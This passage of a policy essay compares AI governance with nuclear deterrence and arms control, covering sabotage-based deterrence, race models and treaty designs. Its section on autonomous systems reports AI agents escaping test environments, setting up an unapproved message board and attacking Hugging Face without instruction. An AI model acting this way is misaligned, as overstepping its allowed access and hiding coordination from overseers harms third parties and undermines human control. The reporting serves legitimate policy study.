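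Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is to aim the threat at especially dangerous methods. A country could then keep most of its AI programme and give up only, for example, using AI systems to design their successors without human involvement. That lowers H. They also say that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't deter, because a country that has to defend its project has less money for research.

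Fear of losing control may deter more effectively. Suppose the government thinks that a successful bid has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster, with a loss of 500. The bid's value on success then falls from 100 to 40, and with L at 20 and no loss from giving up, the required chance falls from 83% to 67%. If the government expects a disaster to be much worse or more likely, no threat is needed to deter it. The same fear could instead encourage a bid if leaders think that a less careful rival will build the system anyway, since they would then lose more by giving up.

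The chance of being stopped, q, is also likely to be lower than it first appears, because the rival has to notice the bid in time, dare to act and then succeed. If the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 60%, q is only 24%.

### Would the threat be believed?

*Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay by David Abecassis that gives his own views rather than the institute's, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table compares how they apply to a nuclear attack and to a bid for superintelligence. The judgements about AI are Abecassis's, and those about nuclear weapons draw largely on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney.

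| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The act involves crossing a red line | Yes, a launch is unmistakable in principle | Doubtful, since general progress brings it closer |
| Others can see the line being crossed | Usually, with some false alarms | Poorly |
| The line is easy to explain | Yes | No, since progress is gradual |
| The other side can carry out its threat | Yes, with a second-strike force | It can probably only cause delay |
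| It would be willing to | Probably, after an attack | Uncertain, above all for open attacks |
| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | Yes | Doubtful without wider punishment |
| The threatened side weighs costs and benefits | Usually | Uncertain, given the stakes |

The conditions about red lines are the hardest to meet because AI advances gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation without human help. They also argue that vague threats can deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response.

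Deterrence is easier to apply to attacks on a power grid than to AI research, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a laboratory that lets AI do 60% of its research looks much like one that lets it do 90%. MIRI adds that a red line at full automation leaves very little time to respond. It would prefer to draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily. But a government would then be threatening force over things that are still mostly used for harmless purposes. It might find this harder to justify to its own public, which could make the line harder to enforce.

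Deterrence also requires rivals to see what is happening inside each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A government could miss a breakthrough, or see a rival stockpiling chips for a public cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Spying to find out more would create another problem, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its technology too.

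Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but mistakes do more harm when governments follow a doctrine of attacking whenever they see a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push countries into accepting inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government could not make the threat convincingly until inspections had shown it what to attack. The government could instead threaten something it can already see, but it would then be coercing a rival over assets that may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

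The time a government would have to respond depends on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research. Abecassis thinks the critical stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Nobody has seen this happen, so neither estimate is reliable. AI Frontiers points out that uncertainty about speed is itself destabilising. A government that thinks it might have only a week will want to act on weaker evidence than one that thinks it has a year.

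It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security, but critics expect developers to spread their work over more sites or move it underground. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games MIRI's author has seen, both countries regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects and both carried on. Such sabotage would slow the race without deterring either country.

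RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a broadly similar conclusion by modeling the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, each side does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Repeated play can change this because each side can respond to the other's earlier moves, but a race that ends in permanent dominance may not allow many rounds.

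### Who deters the saboteur?

A country planning to sabotage a rival has to consider how the rival might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese attack on an American data centre could therefore start the kind of war that MAIM is meant to prevent, and that danger might persuade China to accept the risk of American superintelligence instead of attacking.

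Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that an American project would lead to domination, which it would count as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 200, and an attack with a 50% chance of success would reduce it by 100. If China counts a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000, the attack is worth making only if it carries less than a 1% chance of starting one. If China were certain of domination, it could accept a chance of war of up to 5%. The figures are invented, but the comparison illustrates how doubt about superintelligence weakens the threat of attack.

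Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because sabotage stops the project either way. This deals with the objection that victims could not identify the saboteur, but not with the saboteur's fear of being identified. They also argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that other governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney note that most governments currently regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous.

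Having more rivals makes sabotage more likely. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because it has less hope of catching up. If three rivals each have a 30% chance of stopping a bid for advanced AI, and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. But if each has a 5% chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 14% in any year and nearly 80% over ten years. MAD has a similar problem with false alarms, but a second-strike force lets a country wait to find out whether an attack is real, while a government relying on sabotage has to act before the other side finishes.

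Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, and a 60% chance that it would then delay the American programme by at least six months. If both happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The individual figures are guesses, but breaking the argument into steps shows that MAIM can look plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall.

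### Protect the data centres or expose them?

Mazarr, who works at RAND and co-wrote its original critique of MAIM, thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War was stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, but MAIM makes a first strike the normal way of enforcing the rules. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI research, and make their data centres and infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to recommend resilience.

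These two camps disagree about whether to treat a data centre like a missile or a city. Under MAD, countries protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. Mazarr would protect data centres so that nobody is tempted to strike first, while Hendrycks and Khoja would leave them exposed so that nobody can bid for dominance without risking attack. Data centres will increasingly resemble both missiles and cities, because the same site can serve the civilian economy and build the AI system that others fear.

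Which approach is safer depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. If he is right, protecting data centres has little downside and reduces the temptation to attack. If a short burst of automated research could produce a decisive lead, protection might make it harder for rivals to stop the leading country. Even then, his proposal has the advantage that a government can make its own infrastructure more resilient without its rival's cooperation.

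### Is bombing a reactor the better comparison?

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison fits MAIM's aim better than the one with MAD. Strategists usually call an attack preventive if it removes a later danger, and pre-emptive if it anticipates an imminent attack. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project would be closer to prevention, though defenders of MAIM usually call it pre-emption.

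On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel's government said it had kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used Iraqi sources to argue that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter, in a 2005 study of preventive attacks, also doubted that the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by much.

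Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 worked better. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have built another. The programme seems to have depended on one plant and one foreign supplier. President Assad was also under less pressure to retaliate, because Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018.

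Iran had more sites, more of its own experts and a large stock of enriched uranium. After the attacks of June 2025, a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said it was one to two years. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. It is too early to say whether the attacks prevented a bomb or persuaded Iran that it needs one, and they have made it harder to find out because Iran has since kept inspectors out of the plants.

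Three cases are too few to establish a reliable rule, but they suggest that force works best against a single, visible, foreign-supplied plant, and that a country with its own experts can rebuild in places that are harder to find. Most frontier AI developers resemble Iran in having their own experts, and the United States and China both have far greater resources than Iran. An attack on a large data centre might therefore lead developers to disperse and hide their work, leaving the attacker knowing less about the next project than about the first.

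A short delay could matter more in AI than in the nuclear cases, however. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A defender of MAIM, responding to their article, argued that the danger to a country comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, and that narrowing the gap reduces the danger. Delaying the United States by six months would roughly erase its lead. Stopping Iran's nuclear program for six months changes much less, since Israel is not trying to catch up with Iran.

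The more serious difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Governments have been much more cautious about attacking powerful rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about it in 1963, but Moscow was not interested, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites but did not. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that governments will attack a programme despite serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. The Chinese case shows that this willingness has limits, even against a country that was still weak.

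MAIM combines the aim of a preventive attack with the risks of a confrontation between nuclear powers. Covert sabotage might still be common, since governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war. It could slow a race and warn a rival that its project was causing alarm. But stopping a determined superpower would probably take much heavier attacks, of the kind that nuclear weapons deter.

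### Could an AI lead weaken nuclear deterrence?

All this assumes that nuclear deterrence survives. If a large AI lead could let a country destroy or block its rivals' nuclear forces, winning the race would be much more valuable, and the countries falling behind would have far more reason to attack early.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence by making weapons cheaper. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to do several difficult things at once: find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, keep the other side from launching on warning (firing while the attack is still on its way), and shoot down whatever survives. It also has to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle to the military tasks.

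Pimpale explains how AI could weaken deterrence using the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. AI could do much of the design and engineering work for the leading side. If this cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the ratio would reverse, and the leader could afford to block missiles faster than its rival could build them. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build a disarming force.

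The figures do not quite support the example. Cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, so neither side would have a cost advantage. Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending and administration for another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, between 31% and 51% of the cost would remain. To reach a tenfold reduction, the leader would also have to cut its production costs by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale argues plausibly that much of the price of components pays for engineering and testing, but two launch companies are a narrow basis for a forecast about missile defence.

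Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI would reveal every weapon a country needs to hide. Submarines are quiet, the oceans are vast and noisy, and seawater blocks most signals. AI could combine weak clues from many sensors, but the other side could use decoys, jam the sensors and protect its submarines near its own coast. They cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least the next 20 years. However, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

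Good tracking is far from enough for a disarming attack. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. For a 90% chance of finding them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. This calculation assumes that each search is independent, which would be false if a breakthrough exposed all the submarines at once. Effective missile defences would also let the attacker miss a few. But nobody could test the whole system before using it, and a president would have to trust that an AI had found everything.

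Most of Lalwani and Winter-Levy's doubts depend on the other side having time to respond. They acknowledge that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves too quickly for rivals to adapt, could change the answer. By Pimpale's own estimate, building the hardware would take two to five years. That would give a rival some time, although the rival might not be able to afford an adequate response.

Governments may act long before anyone knows who is right. A country that fears for its nuclear forces can build more warheads, put more of them on alert, or prepare to launch on warning. Kimball reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals because they see gaps in deterrence. If AI adds to these fears, leaders will have less time to decide whether a warning is real. Petrov had only minutes in 1983, though he could assume that Soviet submarines would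 survive if he was wrong.

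## What changes when companies build the technology and many actors compete?

Deterrence, like most of nuclear history, concerns governments that control their own weapons. Private companies, not the American and Chinese governments, build the most capable AI models, and most of these companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models.

### Contractors then, owners now

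Companies also helped make the atomic bomb, but as government contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Congress gave the government sole ownership of fissile material in 1946 and did not let private companies own any until 1964. Contractors still run American weapons plants, but none has ever owned a warhead or decided who could buy one.

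AI developers own their models. In late 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and the strongest Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Governments develop very few models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built.

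These companies lose money by waiting. If a rival will match a new model in seven months, roughly the average lag for Chinese models, a company that spends an extra month on safety tests loses a seventh of the time it has to sell the better product. Investors share that loss, including Microsoft, which has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which have done the same with Anthropic.

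The Foreign Affairs essay that Minval published in Russian gives these incentives as one reason AI will be harder to govern than the bomb. Companies under commercial pressure develop the technology faster than governments can regulate it. But commercial motives sometimes make control easier. A company that sells access to a model has good reason to guard the weights, because a thief could sell the same service.

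### Who decides on a release?

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She thinks the comparison shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress want more than one person to decide on any first use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons also reads Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases as an argument against sole authority in his own industry.

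She thinks the comparison fails because the two decisions face different checks. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while company heads answer mainly to investors. The contrast is fair in principle, but the checks on a president would be weakest in a real crisis, when a launch decision might take minutes. A company prepares a release for months, which gives a regulator time to step in if the law allows it.

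Gibbons sees a deeper difference in "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies, by contrast, depend on spreading their product widely and quickly. She quotes the Foreign Affairs essay, which finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a capability. But companies sometimes limit access. Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, so that they could fix security weaknesses before others exploited them.

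### Can a treaty between states bind companies?

A treaty can bind companies if the governments that sign it pass and enforce the necessary laws. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already do this for their chemical industries. After the Khan network sold enrichment technology through private workshops, the Security Council ordered every country to control its exporters.

Klyman and Piliero prefer the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. They argue that a similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to restrain their own developers. But the space rule has rarely been tested. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, too little to change any government's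 plans. The satellite also belonged to the Soviet state, so the case did not show how a government would be held responsible for a company.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes an agreement modelled on the NPT under which only countries with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay. Regulating companies would become a condition of membership. Somebody would also have to judge whether American and Chinese regulation was good enough, and neither government is likely to accept a verdict against itself.

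The American government showed that it can stop a company quickly when it made Anthropic cut off access to two models in June 2026. But it does not always want more caution than the companies do. According to Gibbons, Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract because of its concerns about lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label the courts found unlawful. A treaty would need governments that are willing and legally able to restrain their developers. LaRoche and Panda have a good case for starting with domestic controls, since a government that cannot control its own companies has little to offer a rival in negotiations.

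A limit on the largest training runs would affect only developers able to exceed it. Nearly all of these are American or Chinese, although critics often stress how many companies and countries work on AI. Klyman and Piliero, who call AI development diffuse, estimated in 2024 that the two countries controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier developers, and each government could enforce it through courts, police and licences, which the IAEA lacks.

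That makes the task easier than critics suggest, at least for a while. But as algorithms improve, developers elsewhere will need less compute to reach the same capability, and anyone can run an open-weight model. An agreement that begins with two countries would then need more members, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to bring in new exporters.

### What the number of actors changes

Suppose each party to an agreement has a 95% chance of keeping to a limit in any year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all *n* parties comply for *t* years is then 0.95 raised to the power *nt*.

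| Parties | All comply for one year | All comply for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |

For ten parties to be as reliable together as these two, each would need about a 99% chance of complying in a year.

Assuming that companies act independently overstates the chance that at least one cheats and understates the chance that all of them do, because companies watch each other and face the same temptations. If a new discovery made cheating attractive, all ten might cheat in the same year. In the extreme case where they always act alike, the chance that everyone complies stays at 95%, however many companies there are. But there is then a 5% chance that they all cheat, which would almost never happen if ten companies acted independently.

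The calculation also leaves out enforcement. Suppose that ten companies each have a 5% chance of attempting a violation in a given year, and that their governments stop nine attempts in ten. Each company's chance of a successful violation falls to 0.5%, and the chance that none of the ten succeeds rises to 95%. If the two governments each have a 95% chance of complying themselves, the agreement has about an 86% chance of lasting the year. That is much closer to the 90% for two parties than to the 60% for ten.

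The number of parties matters less than how badly they want to cheat. Only about a dozen countries, some of them outside the NPT, have built or seriously sought nuclear weapons since 1970. With about 170 countries over 55 years, that is less than one case per 700 country-years. If each of the treaty's roughly 190 members had a 5% chance of breaking it each year, nine or ten would do so annually. Most governments never much wanted nuclear weapons, whereas every frontier AI company wants a better model.

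### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, *c*, from 0 to *μ*, then chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

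A safe victory is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team wins safely, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams with no enmity don't mind who wins, so they have no reason to skimp on safety. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's safe victory is as bad for the losers as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's skill, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, *Δ*. The second team can win only by choosing a level of care below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut corners to win if *es* is greater than *Δ*, and the leader's safest winning choice is

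*s* = *Δ* / *e*

or 1 if that is smaller. More teams make a narrow lead more likely, so the leader takes less care. When no team knows even its own skill, they all choose *s* = *μ* / (*ne*), again with a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

The table gives the average chance of disaster at full enmity when *μ* is 4, meaning skill can matter up to four times as much as care.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
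|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |

Halving the enmity among ten teams lowers the two figures to 20% and 44%, about as much as removing five of the teams would. Improving relations between rivals could thus do as much good as reducing their number. More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows it is only slightly ahead takes more risks than one that knows nothing.

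The results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything and that being careful always slows a team down. AI companies have so far shared the market, and a more reliable AI system may sell better. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Rivals might learn from inspections how close they are, which is the dangerous kind of information, but inspections could also let each side promise to be careful and show that it was doing so.

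In the model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz reviews, each side cares about its rival's strength, as in an arms race, and gains from being first, as in a patent race. An invented example shows how safety research can increase the danger under these conditions. Two rivals can deploy a system now with a 20% chance of disaster, or wait two years and reduce it to 2%. Both choose to wait. Then a safety discovery halves the risks, to 10% and 1%. One rival may now accept the 10% risk and deploy immediately to be first, which raises the danger from 2% to 10%. This happens only if being first is worth a lot and nobody can make the rivals wait. With a regulator that sets the conditions for release, the same discovery would reduce the risk to 1%.

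This result complicates a popular lesson from nuclear history, that rivals should share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, wants an AI equivalent, "a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use". But while a lock does not make a warhead more useful, a method that makes an AI model more reliable may also make it more profitable, and so bring forward its release. Tools that only restrict access or detect misuse would be safer to share.

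A race also depends on what people believe about their rivals. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a uranium bomb. Gibbons, who thinks the Manhattan Project is a misleading frame for AI policy, notes that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. The German project never came close to a bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence of this, but the American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for that reason. Better information about Germany in 1939 might have prevented a race. Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest the opposite, because the teams in it already know that they are racing and are uncertain only about skill.

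### Is there a line between peaceful and dangerous use?

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear non-proliferation benefits from a sharp distinction between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries meant to keep their programmes peaceful. But an AI system has no separate component or setting that makes it dangerous. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes business emails could also write disinformation.

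Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that people also had to negotiate the nuclear line. She points out that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements about where it lies. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most secure ones.

The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is disputed and has moved over time. Klyman and Piliero write that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built its Rokkasho plant to do so for power station fuel. Article V of the NPT treats even nuclear explosions as potentially peaceful, and promises countries without nuclear weapons the benefits of using them for civil engineering. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 for purposes such as stimulating oil fields and digging reservoirs, and India described its 1974 test as peaceful.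 The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests makes no exception for peaceful ones, though it has not taken effect.

Röhrlich's point removes one objection to an AI agreement, since negotiators can draw a line where no natural one exists. But they still need a suitable measure to base it on. Nuclear negotiators argued about how far a country could enrich uranium, but everyone could measure the enrichment. Training compute is also measurable, but it is a much poorer guide to danger. A model's owner can also switch it from designing drugs to designing poisons almost instantly, while a country needs a plant and some time to turn reactor fuel into bomb material.

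Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend rules on conduct. They cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which restricts how American and Soviet warships behave near each other and requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could give similar notice of AI accidents or large training runs. They also cite the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks. That example is less encouraging, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A warship's crew can see when another ship breaks the rules, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know who was responsible.

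### Systems that act on their own

Unlike warheads, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps) can escape containment through their own actions. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and got unauthorised access to the internet.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a task that its designers considered impossible. According to Gibbons, the agents created an unapproved message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among teams. They then used a security weakness to reach the internet and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face for information that would help them finish the task.

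Such behaviour creates a problem for an agreement between states, because a company's agents may attack a foreign network even when its government intends to comply. The country under attack would have to decide, perhaps during a crisis, whether the attack was deliberate. Nuclear forces face a similar problem with accidental and unauthorised launches, and they reduce the risk with coded locks and rules requiring two people to act together. These precautions guard against faults and disobedient officers, but they do not have to withstand thousands of software agents trying one route after another.

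Scale makes rare failures likely. If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, and the tests are independent, 10,000 tests give a 63% chance of at least one escape. Copies of the same model are not independent because they share the same flaws, so they may all behave well for a long time and then fail together. Gibbons wants stricter standards for test environments, later release of the more capable models, and strict limits on letting AI systems improve themselves.

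### Has AI had its warning?

Whether the 2026 incidents count as a warning depends partly on whom they are supposed to convince. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, they alarmed officials in Washington, but their meaning is unclear. They happened far from most people's daily lives and have not caused large-scale damage, so they are unlikely, on their own, to produce the lasting political pressure that an oversight system needs. The essay argues that AI has not yet had an event comparable to Hiroshima, and that the world must not wait for one. Gibbons gives the Hugging Face attack more weight, arguing that it shows advanced AI is already much harder to keep under control than a nuclear weapon.

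Others are already comparing AI to the atomic bomb. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that experts in Silicon Valley expect AI to begin training its own successors within a couple of years. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* compares recent warnings from AI companies' employees and executives with the magazine's own editorial from the days after Hiroshima, which called for a world authority to control the bomb. *One World or None*, a collection of essays on the same theme by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, was a bestseller in 1946. The Baruch Plan failed that same year, so the destruction of two cities and widespread alarm were not enough to produce an agreement.

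Röhrlich considers it too simple to call nuclear governance a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Klyman and Piliero do. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create, and several people involved in the early years doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to draw attention away from its military side.

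The events that later led to tighter nuclear rules were much smaller than Hiroshima. India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed specific gaps, and exporters and inspectors closed some of them without much public pressure. By that standard, the 2026 incidents could well serve as a warning. They show that test environments leak, and the companies and officials who learned this are best placed to fix it. But in 1974 and 1991 a treaty already existed with rules to improve, and AI has no equivalent.

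The harm from AI may never come as a single decisive event. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* compares AI with nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The paper predicts that disinformation, polarisation and damage to democratic life will build up through many connected systems. Gradual damage would make agreement harder because it has several possible causes, and companies and governments that benefit from AI could dispute each one.

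## What would states have to agree on, and how close are they?

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND trace the NPT to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and their shared wish to stop the bomb from spreading. According to Hatz, this leads them to think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a common idea of "AI stability" and see what they would gain from joint restraint.

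### Are the United States and China there yet?

The superpowers did not have to be equal to be vulnerable to each other. In 1968 the United States had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Soviet missiles could already destroy American cities. China could therefore be behind in AI and still reach an agreement with the United States, but each government would have to believe that winning the race would not make it safe.

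There is a case for believing this. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI with human-level abilities in all areas will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He also thinks it could let many more people obtain weapons of mass destruction, a danger that the United States and China would share. RAND's game model of the race, by Philip Root, gives some support to this view. Both sides choose sabotage if they play only once, but when Root adds the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, he finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

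A shared belief that racing is dangerous can make a deal possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that the winner of the race gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and a deal would divide the 100 between them. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want at least 80. If China thinks it has a 50% chance, it will want at least 50. Together they want 130, so they cannot agree. Now suppose both believe that racing has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each would lose 100. The United States then expects 62 from racing (90% of 80, minus 10), and China expects 35. These add up to 97, so a deal is just possible. If only China believes in the danger, the two still want 115, so they cannot agree.

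In public, neither government acts as if the danger outweighs the prize. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November 2026, "We must stay ahead." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Both governments can therefore expect to do well by racing, as in the example.

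States are even further from a common interest in stopping the spread of advanced AI. By the mid-1960s neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates serious negotiations from 1965. They made progress after Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet whose crews would have included West Germans. The United States and China, by contrast, are competing to supply AI to other countries. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The United States wants other countries to build on American chips and models.

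The two governments may still share a narrower interest in keeping the most dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals. An agreement on guarding the weights of models that can help design a pathogen would fit that interest much better than one on AI in general. But it would require Beijing to restrict which weights its companies publish, and publishing weights is one of their main ways of competing with American firms.

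### Five designs

The main proposals differ most in what they ask of the countries that are ahead.

| Design | What it forbids | What it offers | What it inspects | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | Frontier projects that fail safety standards | Help with safety and peaceful uses | Projects above a threshold | Limits on deployment, or referral to governments |
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated frontier development by members | A share of AI's benefits | Developers, through national regulators | Loss of access to chips |
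| NPT+ | Spread of advanced AI beyond a few countries, and some uses | A share of AI's benefits | Less than a worldwide cap would require | Pressure from other countries, as under the NPT |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Superintelligence, and training above compute limits | Protection from a common danger | Chips and data centres | "Reasonable measures", also against outsiders |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence | Protection from a common danger | Chip supply and data centres | Export controls and sanctions |

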